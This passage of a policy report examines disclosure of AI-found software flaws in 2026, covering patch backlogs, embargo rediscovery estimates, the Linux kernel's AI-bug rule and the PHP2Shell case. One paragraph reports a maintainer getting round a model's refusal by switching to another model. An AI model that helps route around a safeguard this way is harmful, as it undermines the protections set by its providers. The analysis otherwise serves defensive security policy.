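Patching also can't prevent intrusions that don't exploit a flaw. Verizon's 2025 data breach study found that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases and with stolen credentials in 22%. In the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2024, the figures were 33% and 16%. The two firms see different victims, which probably explains some of the difference. Both sets predate the surge of 2026, and exploits may have a larger share now. But if every organization in Mandiant's sample had installed every patch on the day it came out, the roughly two thirds of intrusions that didn't begin with an exploit would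 still have been possible, as would any that used a zero-day.

### The measurement that is missing

The evidence suggests that the bottleneck differs from one kind of software to another. Large vendors searching their own code are finding and fixing more flaws, with no measured slowdown. Small open source projects seem short of time to check and fix the flaws others report. Operators have been slow to install fixes since long before AI. The evidence doesn't show which bottleneck now causes the most harm, because the available records treat each stage separately and mostly leave out flaws that are stuck partway.

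Repair times can stay steady while the backlog of reports grows. Suppose a project receives 70 reports a month and can deal with 40. After a year, 360 reports are waiting. If the maintainers always take the newest reports first, the ones they finish will have short, stable repair times while hundreds of others sit untouched. The Zero Day Initiative's figures and Mosk's study can't rule this out.

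To find the shortage, researchers would have to follow the same flaws through every stage and count how many are waiting at each one every month. A random sample of an AI model's findings would be enough if it included findings nobody had checked or reported. For each finding, researchers would need the dates when the model flagged it, a person confirmed it, the maintainer received it, the project released a fix, and half of the affected machines had that fix. They would also need to separate large vendors from small projects and record any attacks along the way.

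If the largest backlog were suspected flaws waiting to be confirmed, more analysts and a good clearinghouse would help most. If it were confirmed flaws waiting for patches, money for maintainers and AI tools that write fixes would do more. If it were released fixes that operators had not yet installed, automatic updates, government orders and help for organizations without technical staff would be more useful.

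Anthropic is well placed to start, since it already publishes how many of the flaws it reported maintainers have fixed, and it knows how many findings it hasn't sent. The last date is the hardest to get, because neither finders nor maintainers can see whether users have installed a fix. Faber's team did something similar for DNS servers in 2008 by watching network traffic, and Tenable did it for Log4Shell by scanning its customers' systems. Neither method works for every kind of software, but either would show whether fixes for AI-found flaws are reaching the computers that need them.

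## Can flaws still be kept secret until they are fixed?

People who know about a flaw have to keep quiet until someone has checked it and written a patch, and the backlogs of 2026 lengthen that wait. AI also strengthens two old threats to the secret. Outsiders can find the flaw themselves by running a similar model over the same code, or they can have a model work it out from a clue, such as a public patch or a rumor.

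### Rediscovery and clues

People found the same flaws independently long before AI. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) names six parties, including a CERT/CC analyst, that separately found the same Windows flaw in 2009. Others may have found it too and kept it for attacks.

In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 exploits for undisclosed flaws and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15 to 20%, but they looked at heavily searched software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers. AI has probably raised both rates, since more people now search with the same tools.

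Clues have also ended embargoes without AI. The five-day embargo on the Linux flaw Dirty Frag lasted under four hours because the fix was already in the kernel's public code. Jericho describes how Brad Spengler, a security researcher, posted a link to the change without comment. A researcher calling himself _SiCk, who had no inside knowledge, guessed that the change was a security fix, worked out the flaw and published an exploit.

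AI lowers the skill this takes. The security company Aisle isolated the code in which Mythos had found its best-known flaws and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This was much easier than searching a whole operating system, so it doesn't show that cheap models can match Mythos. But somebody who has seen a suspicious patch already knows where to look, as Aisle's models did.

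Anil Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer who tried this with his own AI agent, thinks a rumor of a flaw is enough to find it. Schneier quotes him as saying he could have been exploiting the flaw well before the public patch. If so, attackers can start at the first rumor, and a project that takes a week or two to review and release a fix will be too late. Safeguards on one company's model don't help much, since Madhavapeddy switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro when Claude Fable refused the task, according to Willison.

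His example favors his argument, though, because the flaw he was repairing in a web library was a familiar type of mistake that anyone can test with one web request. Flaws in how a program manages memory are usually much harder to exploit, even for someone who knows where they are.

### An illustrative calculation

The chance that a flaw stays secret depends heavily on how many groups are searching for it. Suppose *k* other groups are searching the same software, and each has a chance *r* of finding a given flaw in any month. If they search steadily and independently, the chance that none of them finds it in *T* months is exp(−*krT*), where *krT* is the expected number of rediscoveries. The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

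| Other groups searching (*k*) | Each group's monthly chance (*r*) | Length of embargo (*T*) | Chance that nobody else finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 3 months | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 3 months | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2 weeks | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1 week | 0.79 |

With two groups, a three-month embargo usually holds. With 20 better-equipped groups it almost never does, but a one-week embargo still holds about four times in five. The RAND estimate implies a 98.5% chance that a three-month embargo holds, and the upper browser estimate implies about 95%, so even the first row is based on a higher rediscovery rate than researchers measured in 2017.

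The formula counts every rediscovery as a failure, but many finders are defenders. The researchers who independently found Spectre and Meltdown joined the embargo and did no harm. If only two of the 20 groups in the table were attackers, the chance that neither found the flaw in three months would be 0.74 rather than 0.05. The roughly one-in-four chance that an attacker finds it would still be serious for widely used software.

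Discoveries also cluster in time, because many groups run each new AI model on the same popular projects within a few weeks of its release. Most of the risk that someone else finds the same flaw may then fall in the first days of an embargo, when a one-week embargo is no safer than a three-month one. In that case, the table overstates how much a shorter embargo helps.

Flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. If each group had a 0.10 chance per month of finding any given flaw in the easy half, and nobody else could ever find the other half, the average chance would still be 0.05. An embargo would be nearly useless for the easy half and safe for the rest. Whoever finds a flaw therefore has to judge which kind it is, and one that turned up on the first run of a public tool is probably easy to find.

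Finally, the formula does not account for the harm a rushed patch can do. It can break working software, or leave part of the flaw open while showing attackers where to look.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel's developers acted on the belief that researchers using AI tend to find the same bugs at about the same time. In *Documentation*, a May 8 message to the kernel's mailing list, Tarreau (2026) proposed that anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public". In the security team's experience, he wrote, bugs found this way "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day."

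Tarreau said reporters should keep only the reproducer (the program or steps that trigger the bug) private, because publishing it could cause harm. They should say that they have one, and the maintainers can ask for it.

Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) approved the text the next morning. Tarreau replied that he would add another developer's comments. He said he was starting to find the rules for public and private reports complicated and would try to separate them later, but he didn't want to delay the text because it could already help. The kernel's documentation now includes the requirement.

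The rule depends on the tool rather than the flaw, so it treats a bug that took an expert weeks of expensive AI searching the same as one found with a single prompt. Jeremy Stanley's doubt about costly AI searches applies here. As more researchers use AI, the rule could also cover nearly every report. It also gives reporters who want private handling a reason not to mention AI. The same document advises reporters who are unsure whether a bug is a security issue to report it privately, which is in tension with the rule.

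Withholding the reproducer may not delay attackers for long, because a capable model can often write one from a description of the bug. It still keeps a ready-made attack away from people without the skill or budget to make their own, and it requires no extra work from the reporter. The rule makes most sense for the kernel itself, because many people search it with the same tools and its fixes appear in public code anyway. It would suit a little-known project less well, since the finder may be the only person looking for bugs there.

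### PHP2Shell

In autumn 2026, an embargo covered two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of all websites, according to some estimates. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. They were in PHP's memory management and error handling, which nearly every request passes through, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code was sound.

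The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains both flaws. PHP stops any request that uses too much memory. If a request hit the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built internal data behind and later use it as if it were valid. In the other flaw, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, and a later request could then use that memory.

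A PHP developer had seen the first signs of the memory-limit flaw in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every possible fix seemed likely to break existing software, create new ways to crash servers, or force changes on many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a structural failure and says the team is moving toward majority decisions.

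#### Three finders in two weeks

Outsiders found the flaw at nearly the same time in the summer. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30 under Patch the Planet, OpenAI's program for finding and fixing flaws in open source software. On August 11, a Calif researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model reported a way to run code on a server. OpenAI separately reported the same underlying cause that day. The cloud security company Wiz made its first finding on August 19, confirmed attacks on the website systems Drupal and WordPress within two days, and reported both flaws on August 24.

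This is the clustering Tarreau described. Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool, so its search wasn't fully independent of Calif's. All three finders were defenders who reported the flaw privately, though Calif let some details slip the day before the release.

The accounts differ on how quickly PHP responded. The Foundation says the fix was its security staff's top priority from August 11. According to Wiz's timeline, quoted by Willison, PHP did not acknowledge Wiz's report until September 21, four weeks after it arrived. Both can be true if the team was already working on the flaw and left Wiz's duplicate report unanswered until then.

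PHP's maintainers led the repair, and other organizations were brought in gradually. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes work with Wiz, Cloudflare and others to prepare protections before disclosure. OpenAI and its partners then brought in the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the National Cyber Director's office, CISA and agencies abroad. More distributors and hosting providers would be told once the plans were settled, and the public would be told on October 22.

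#### The last four days

The embargo failed shortly before it was due to end. The times below come from the Foundation and from honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's findings, and *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports a security company's own findings.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 17 | Somebody tries the exploit on an Amazon decoy through an anonymizing network | Tsai |
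| October 20, 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers spread online, with a wrong release time and severity score but no technical details | Willison |
| October 20, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming release and moves it forward by a day | Willison |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit at work, and copies survive after the company deletes it | Willison |
| October 20, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive their first request shaped like the exploit | OffSeq |
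| October 21, 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several exploits | Tsai |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes | The PHP Foundation |
| October 21, 16:21 | OffSeq's decoys receive the first attempts of a different type | OffSeq |

Exploits appeared 11 hours after the identifiers leaked. This fits Madhavapeddy's claim that a rumor is enough, but it is a poor test because Calif's video revealed some details, and the Foundation thinks the video sped up the attackers' work. In 2008, Pieter de Boer took 51 hours to find the DNS flaw after Kaminsky's announcement, without a video to help him.

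The October 17 attempt is more worrying because it came three days before any public hint of the flaw. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of it. A shorter embargo would have been the remedy if the attacker found the flaw independently, but if someone inside the embargo leaked it, the remedy would have been to tell fewer people.

Responsibility for the public leak is disputed. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the Foundation blamed Chainguard, which runs the Athena coalition. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, a forum user admitted spreading the news and said they hadn't known of any restriction. An embargo binds only those who agreed to it, so an outsider who sees a leaked detail may repeat it in good faith.

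#### After the release

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators trying to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package, and how to tell whether it had taken effect. Large hosts did better, and DreamHost, for example, applied the fix across its whole network.

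The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, but the new releases covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, and many servers run older ones. Even an installed fix may not be in effect, because an old PHP process can keep running after the package has changed, as Syed and Khan (2026) point out in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*.

Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell were common, but successes were rarer. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the release, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gave a less alarming account. Both accounts can be true, because thousands of requests can fail. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded the first confirmed success on a decoy running the last unpatched 8.4 release. On October 25, researchers at the security company Dream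 found traces of what looked like a Chinese AI-assisted campaign. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a kernel exploit to take full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government.

The computer scientist Steve Bagley suggested that the toll was modest because the attack needs several requests to reach the same slot on the server. That is easy on a test machine but hard on a busy one, where other visitors' requests keep changing the order. By contrast, many exploits for a pair of WordPress flaws in July came out almost as soon as the flaws were public, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*. Later exploits worked against arbitrary targets, and several groups used them to install backdoors. The damage may depend as much on how hard a flaw is to exploit as on how long it stayed secret.

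The ten weeks of private work didn't produce a complete fix either. On October 26, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a related flaw that would not get an emergency patch. In late November, a further flaw, phpAfterShell, reopened the original route of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). A patch rushed out in August would probably have had more gaps.

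Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, called the process a model in some ways until it broke down at the critical moment, which seems fair. The first report came 71 days before the release, and the first known attack attempt came on day 67. If Calif had published in August, attackers would have known about a severe flaw in most of the web before defenders had a patch. But decoys detect only attackers who scan widely, so someone using the flaw against a few chosen targets could have gone unnoticed all summer.

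### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI turned the PHP response into a general process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build and test a fix. They also point frontier models at the patch to look for ways around it and for similar flaws.
2. Organizations that need time get a head start. A distributor can adapt the fix to an older release, for example, and a security company can write rules that block the attack before it reaches the software.
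3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and keep helping operators install the fix.

Who hears about a flaw early depends on whether an organization protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision, and each recipient gets only the information its job requires, which may range from signs of an attack to a working exploit. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if attackers use the flaw, if it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if delay puts users at greater risk.

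Little of this is new to CERT/CC, which notified 150 vendors in stages in 2008. Checking a patch with the same kind of model that attackers will use on it is newer and seems clearly worthwhile. The triggers for revising the date also seem clearly worthwhile, since PHP had to improvise when the news got out.

The process doesn't settle how many people to tell, and OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for advice. For example, if each organization independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the secret would hold 82% of the time with 20 organizations and 37% of the time with 100. But any organization left out, as small cloud companies were with Spectre and Meltdown, starts work on the same day as the attackers. The best compromise is probably to first tell the few firms that can protect many others, then tell everyone else as late as possible while still leaving them time to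 prepare.

Syed and Khan propose a technical check on such decisions. In their system, a human approval to share a flaw covers only the stated recipients, text and version of the evidence, and any change cancels it. Their test program accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones, but they had constructed every case themselves. The system could stop an organization from sending the wrong file to the wrong people, but they acknowledge that it couldn't stop a recipient from passing on what it had legitimately received.

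### How deadlines have moved

Google's Project Zero made the 90-day deadline familiar. When it began in 2014, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then published it, whether or not a fix was ready. In 2021 it began allowing time for users to install updates. If a vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details. Vendors had seven days to fix a flaw already under attack.

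In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The trial was meant to warn the downstream companies that would have to pass on the fix. This looks riskier after PHP2Shell, because the news that leaked on October 20 was much the same kind of information. Routine notices about many products are a weaker signal than a sudden rumor of a critical flaw in PHP, but anyone with a capable model can still use them to decide where to search.

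Elsewhere, disclosure deadlines have moved in opposite directions. GNOME cut its own to 30 days, and the Linux kernel has in effect set it to zero for bugs found with AI. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left deadlines open-ended by default, and the company is now asking how long disclosure windows should run. Each policy suits the organization that set it. The kernel's maintainers receive many duplicate reports and can ship a fix themselves. OpenAI reports flaws to projects that may have three volunteers, and a fixed deadline would mostly penalize them for being short of people.

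The 30 days after a fix have lost much of their value now that a model like Mythos can turn a patch into an exploit within hours. Once a fix is public, defenders should assume that attackers understand the flaw.

### Which flaws still suit an embargo

The case for an embargo is strongest when a few organizations can protect many people before the flaw becomes public. The PHP flaw met that test because Cloudflare and the large hosts could act for millions of sites, and the DNS flaw met it too. Processor flaws also qualify, since a fix takes months and publishing early would leave users with no defense. In all these cases, responders should have a public warning and a stopgap ready from the first week in case the flaw leaks.

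The case for secrecy is weak when the flaw is an ordinary bug in open source code that a common AI tool can find in an afternoon and a few lines can fix. A few days of private work are enough to write and test the fix, and waiting longer mainly gives others time to find the bug. If the fix has to be made in a public code repository, the embargo effectively ends when the first change becomes visible, so the release should follow within hours. If attackers are already using the flaw, secrecy helps only them.

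That leaves a large middle group of serious flaws in moderately popular software, and how long to keep those secret depends on how fast others find them. Maintainers already hold the best data on this, because each duplicate report to the kernel's security list, to PHP or through GitHub's private form shows that someone else found the same flaw. If those projects published, for each flaw, the date of the first private report, the dates of later independent ones and the tools the finders used, researchers could calculate what share of flaws gets a second finder within a week, a month or 90 days. They would need to separate flaws found with AI from the rest, and popular projects from obscure ones.

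Attackers don't file reports, so researchers would also have to search old honeypot records after each release, as Amazon did, for attempts made during the embargo. A controlled test could provide some of the evidence still missing. Two teams would search the same code with different models and compare their lists. Suppose one found 100 flaws, the other found 80, and 20 were on both lists. The second team would have rediscovered a fifth of the first team's finds, and the code would contain roughly 400 flaws that such tools can find (100 times 80, divided by 20). That total would be distorted because both teams would tend to find the easy flaws, but an embargo depends on the overlap. If the overlap stayed near a fifth after months of searching, long embargoes would still be reasonable for many flaws. If two teams with public tools shared most of their finds within a week, the Linux kernel's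 rule would be right for nearly everyone.

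## Can the bodies set norms that others follow?

The Linux kernel's rule on bugs found with AI applies only to people who report bugs to the kernel, while GNOME, Google and OpenAI have each set different deadlines for themselves. Someone who uses a model to look for bugs in several hundred projects may face dozens of different rules, and no rule at all in many projects. A norm would give them one shared expectation to follow without the force of law. The technical governance bodies have tried to set such norms for more than twenty years, with very uneven results.

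### The draft that the IETF turned away

In February 2002, Steve Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake asked the IETF to adopt their rules for reporting flaws as a Best Current Practice, its category for recommended conduct. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* proposed that the finder of a flaw would tell the vendor and then wait 30 days before publishing details. The vendor would keep a special email address for reports and acknowledge each one within seven days.

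They withdrew the draft a month later. *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water* (McWilliams, 2002) reports that IETF members had objected that the draft did not deal with technical protocols. Christey saw no way to reach consensus on that point, however good this draft or a later one might be.

The objection about scope may not be the whole explanation. In 1998 the IETF had published a Best Current Practice on what the public should expect from incident response teams, which isn't about protocols either. But that document asked teams to describe their own services, while Christey and Wysopal's draft would have told independent researchers when they could publish their findings. Some of those researchers thought the vendors would benefit most. Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian security consultant, warned that vendors could use the standard to call researchers irresponsible and draw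 attention away from their own faulty products. The heads of security at Microsoft and Oracle had advised Christey and Wysopal on the draft, which is unlikely to have eased his concern.

*Security Proposal in Jeopardy* (Fisher, 2002) reported that the proposal's future was unclear. Wysopal's employer joined Microsoft, Oracle and others in a new industry group, the Organization for Internet Safety, which published its own guidelines in 2003. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 followed in 2014, twelve years after the draft. It is narrower than the draft and mainly covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, with little on the finder's conduct. In 2020 the US Congress told NIST to align its guidelines for federal agencies and their suppliers with the standard, which gave a voluntary text some force for companies that sell to the government.

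### Monitoring and forged addresses

The IETF had much more success with a rule about its own documents. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's files on mass surveillance by the NSA and its partners. Within a year the IETF had approved RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig. They classed the large-scale collection of internet traffic as a technical attack, regardless of who does it or why, and asked designers to make it harder where they can. Designers of new protocols must be ready to explain how they considered such monitoring. The IETF's steering group reviews every standard before publication and can hold up one whose designers ignored the issue.

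Later protocols reveal far less to someone watching the network. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that protects web traffic, hides the server's certificate, which earlier versions sent in the clear. It also drops an old way of agreeing on keys, which let anyone who stole a server's key decrypt traffic recorded years before. RFC 7258 isn't the only reason for these changes, since browser makers and large websites were moving to encryption anyway.

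The refusals also had limited effect. Banks and data center operators had used the old method to inspect traffic on their own networks, and they asked the TLS working group for a way to keep doing so. The group didn't adopt their proposals, but in 2018 the European standards body ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3 that allowed this inspection. Most of the web uses the IETF's version.

BCP 38, published in 2000, is also a Best Current Practice, and it has done much worse. Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, but the basic protocol doesn't stop a sender from writing in someone else's. An attacker can send a short question to thousands of DNS servers under a victim's address, and the servers will send their much longer answers to the victim. BCP 38 proposes that networks stop this at the source. An internet provider knows which addresses it gave its customers,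 so it can drop any packet a customer sends under a different one.

A provider pays for its filter, but other networks' customers get the protection. Suppose a filter costs a provider $10,000 a year and prevents $1 million of damage, spread evenly over 1,000 networks. The internet as a whole saves far more than the filter costs, but the provider's own share of the saving is $1,000. The provider also can't protect itself by filtering, because the attacks that hit it come from networks that don't filter.

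Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, measured the result with a program that volunteers run on their own connections. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks tested let forged packets out. The researchers contacted operators, who fixed 352 blocks of addresses, but roughly ten times as many stayed open. Volunteers interested in network security may use better-run providers than most people, so the true share could be higher.

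### Three smaller successes

In 2002 the IETF turned down Christey and Wysopal's draft rules, which among other things asked each vendor to provide a special address for vulnerability reports. Twenty years later it published a format for giving that address, the security.txt file (RFC 9116). The file sits at a fixed place on a website and contains the address and an expiry date. It helps the site's owner by getting reports to the right people, and anyone can check whether a site has one. Surveys have found it on a minority of large sites and very few small ones. Sites can usually omit it without consequence, but there are exceptions. In 2023, for instance, the Netherlands told its public bodies to publish the file or explain why they hadn't.

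A British government security center created the Traffic Light Protocol in the early 2000s. FIRST standardized it in 2016 and revised it in 2022. Its color labels spread because they help the people who use them. A recipient who shares a sensitive warning more widely than its label allows may not get the next one. That threat works only when the sender finds out who leaked the warning, which becomes harder as more people receive it.

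FIRST's guidelines for disclosing vulnerabilities that involve many parties have had less influence. They cover flaws that affect a whole chain of suppliers, and they advise building relationships in advance and involving a coordinator such as CERT/CC when the person who finds a flaw can't reach everyone affected. FIRST published the guidelines in 2017 and revised them in 2020. Also in 2017, Google and the chipmakers shared details of Spectre and Meltdown with only a small group, which did not include CERT/CC. A company that follows the guidelines gives up some control over sensitive information, and outsiders can't tell during an embargo whether it is following them.

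### What makes a norm spread

These cases suggest that a voluntary norm spreads when adopters gain from it, others can see who complies, and someone can refuse those who don't. RFC 7258 met all three conditions within the IETF, while BCP 38 meets none of them well. The other cases partly meet the conditions and have had intermediate adoption. security.txt is useful and easy to check, but few people can require it. The Traffic Light Protocol has an effective penalty for leaks, but leaks are hard to trace.

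These conditions were drawn from only six cases, so it is unsurprising that they fit those cases. RFC 7258 also had support from the shock of Snowden's disclosures, which a standards body cannot reproduce. The conditions can still help identify what could go wrong with a new norm. The table applies them to seven proposed norms for flaws found with AI.

| Norm | Who gains and who pays | Can others see compliance? | Body that could own it | Who could enforce it |
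|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human checks each finding before reporting it | Maintainers gain; finders pay | Only by checking the report | OpenSSF | Maintainers and reporting platforms, by refusing repeat offenders |
| Finders remove duplicates | Maintainers gain; finders pay | Partly, since other private reports are hidden | CVE Program | Whoever can see reports from many finders |
| A tested fix comes with the report | Both gain; finders pay more | Yes, by running the tests | OpenSSF | Maintainers, by taking such reports first |
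| Finders match their pace to the project's capacity | Maintainers gain; finders lose speed | Yes, by the project | FIRST or OpenSSF | Maintainers, with CERT/CC for disputes |
| Finders state that they used AI | Maintainers gain; honest finders may lose | Rarely | OpenSSF, with each project free to vary it | Nobody reliably |
| Reports are machine-readable | Both gain at high volume | Yes, automatically | IETF | Platforms such as GitHub, through their forms |
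| AI companies become numbering authorities | Both gain | Yes, on a public list | CVE Program | The program's roots |

The owners in the table are suggestions, and several bodies could claim the same norm. OpenSSF (2026) recently joined Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC), a group that wants to map the overlapping initiatives on AI security standards.

### Checking before reporting

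In April, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open source projects for cloud computing, warned in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that people without expertise could now produce invalid reports that look convincing. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online forum on the subject that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Participants described reports that looked professional even when they were wrong. Erick Galinkin of Nvidia had seen fabricated evidence and bugs that no attacker could use in practice. Stig Palmquist, who works with the main archive of Perl software, said that long reports make even genuine findings harder to assess.

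OpenSSF has written the fullest advice on how to check. In May Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, offered maintainers and researchers a first practical guide. On October 20 OpenSSF (2026) released a second, *Finding and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities Using AI*, from two of its working groups. It avoids advice tied to particular tools, because those change too quickly. Its main points are:

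- Use one step to list possible flaws and a separate step to confirm them. An AI agent that does both at once often dismisses real flaws.
- Run the AI repeatedly and in different ways, since a single run will probably miss things.
- Keep the AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and have a person approve risky actions.
- Turn every fixed flaw into an automatic test, so that it can't quietly return.

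The guide is free, but OpenSSF can't require anyone to read it. A planned online course will end with an exam, which might at least give newcomers a way to show that they know the basics.

Checking has the same weakness as BCP 38, because the finder does the work and the maintainer benefits. But forged packets hide their sender, while a report usually comes from an account that the maintainers can block. This gives maintainers power over a company like Anthropic, which reports to hundreds of projects under its own name and wants a good reputation. They have less power over the many people now reporting their first flaw.

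Projects can also stop paying for reports. curl had offered rewards since 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15% of reports described real flaws in earlier years, but only about 5% did in 2025. If each report takes four hours to check, maintainers went from spending less than 27 hours per real flaw to about 80. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the rewards on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for careless reports. He also warned in curl's security.txt file that the project would ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time.

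Report quality recovered later in the year, but AI models also improved, so it is hard to say how much the decision helped. Careful researchers also lose their pay when rewards end. The CVE Program now encourages AI companies to look for flaws in products that no longer offer rewards, which would replace some of those researchers' work.

The AI companies' practice is less consistent than their promises. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding it reports. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) shows that 63% of the flaws it had reported by November 2 went straight to maintainers without a check by the outside security firms it hires, and it warns that these may include false positives. Its own staff may have reviewed many of them. If they didn't, most of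 the reports went out without the human review that Anthropic describes as its general practice.

Some maintainers want bug reports that no human has checked. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, October 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a new service that sends unreviewed, model-written reports to projects that opt in. A project with good tools of its own may prefer to get reports early and check them itself. So the norm could be that a human checks reports before they are sent, unless the maintainers ask for unchecked ones.

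Human checking also delays reports of real flaws. By November the outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 flaws, but only about 1,860 had reached maintainers. Some of the other 4,100 will be duplicates, but Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting for lack of capacity.

### Duplicates and fixes

An honest finder can't fully obey a norm against duplicate reports, because they can search public records and the project's open issues but can't see what others have reported privately. Even large companies have this problem. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the July forum that organizations find a flaw themselves and then receive a report of the same flaw from outside months later.

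Anthropic's ledger of findings makes compliance more visible but doesn't help match duplicate reports. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. When it later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. Outsiders will also be able to see how long the company held a finding before reporting it. But two finders who describe the same flaw in different words produce unrelated fingerprints, so matching duplicates requires someone who can read both reports.

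A finder who stops to check also risks losing credit if only the first reporter gets it. In August, the CVE Board asked for a small group to review how the program handles scope, duplicates and credit in AI-assisted discovery, and to recommend any needed changes.

A norm of attaching a tested fix has better prospects. The finder gains too, because maintainers can run the tests themselves and act on the report sooner. Christopher Robinson, who works on security at the Linux Foundation, told the forum that reports should come with proof, tests and a proposed patch where possible. Google's *From finding to fixing* describes how OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open source projects, now looks for the root cause of a flaw and delivers a patch with the report. Anthropic includes candidate patches when it has them, labels where they came from and offers to help the maintainer finish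 them.

"Tested" is the hard part, because a patch can pass a project's tests and still be wrong. OpenSSF wants a person to review every AI patch before a project accepts it. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said at the forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed all of them. A bank that knows its own systems can judge a patch more easily than a stranger who sends one to a volunteer. Some projects don't want patches from strangers, and the CVE Program makes an exception for those projects in the pilot it has designed for AI companies.

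### Pace and deadlines

Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* adds that its teams consider the severity of the findings and how many reports the maintainers already have. Reported flaws still far outnumber patched ones. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones on May 22. By November 2, the totals were 5,087 and 629. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, and projects patched about 100.

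Some of that gap is delay, because patches always come later than reports. But on January 1, 2027, Anthropic will also shorten its deadlines from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for all others. It will then aim to publish each flaw at its deadline, or when a patch comes out, if that is sooner. The 30-day deadline matches the one Christey and Wysopal proposed in 2002. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of another seven.

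Short deadlines conflict with a manageable pace of reporting. Suppose Anthropic has found ten serious flaws in the compression library, and the three volunteers can fix four a month. If it reports all ten at once, six are still open on day 30 and about four when a 14-day extension ends. If it reports four a month, the volunteers meet every deadline, but for the first month they don't know about the other six, which an attacker could find. Which is better depends on how likely an attacker is to find the unreported flaws, and nobody has good figures for that yet.

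Under its policy, Anthropic also aims to pass a case to an outside coordinator when the maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of its 5,087 reports, leaving 1,452 without a reply. Some of those were recent, but sending most of them to CERT/CC would have strained a coordinator that already turns away valid cases for lack of staff.

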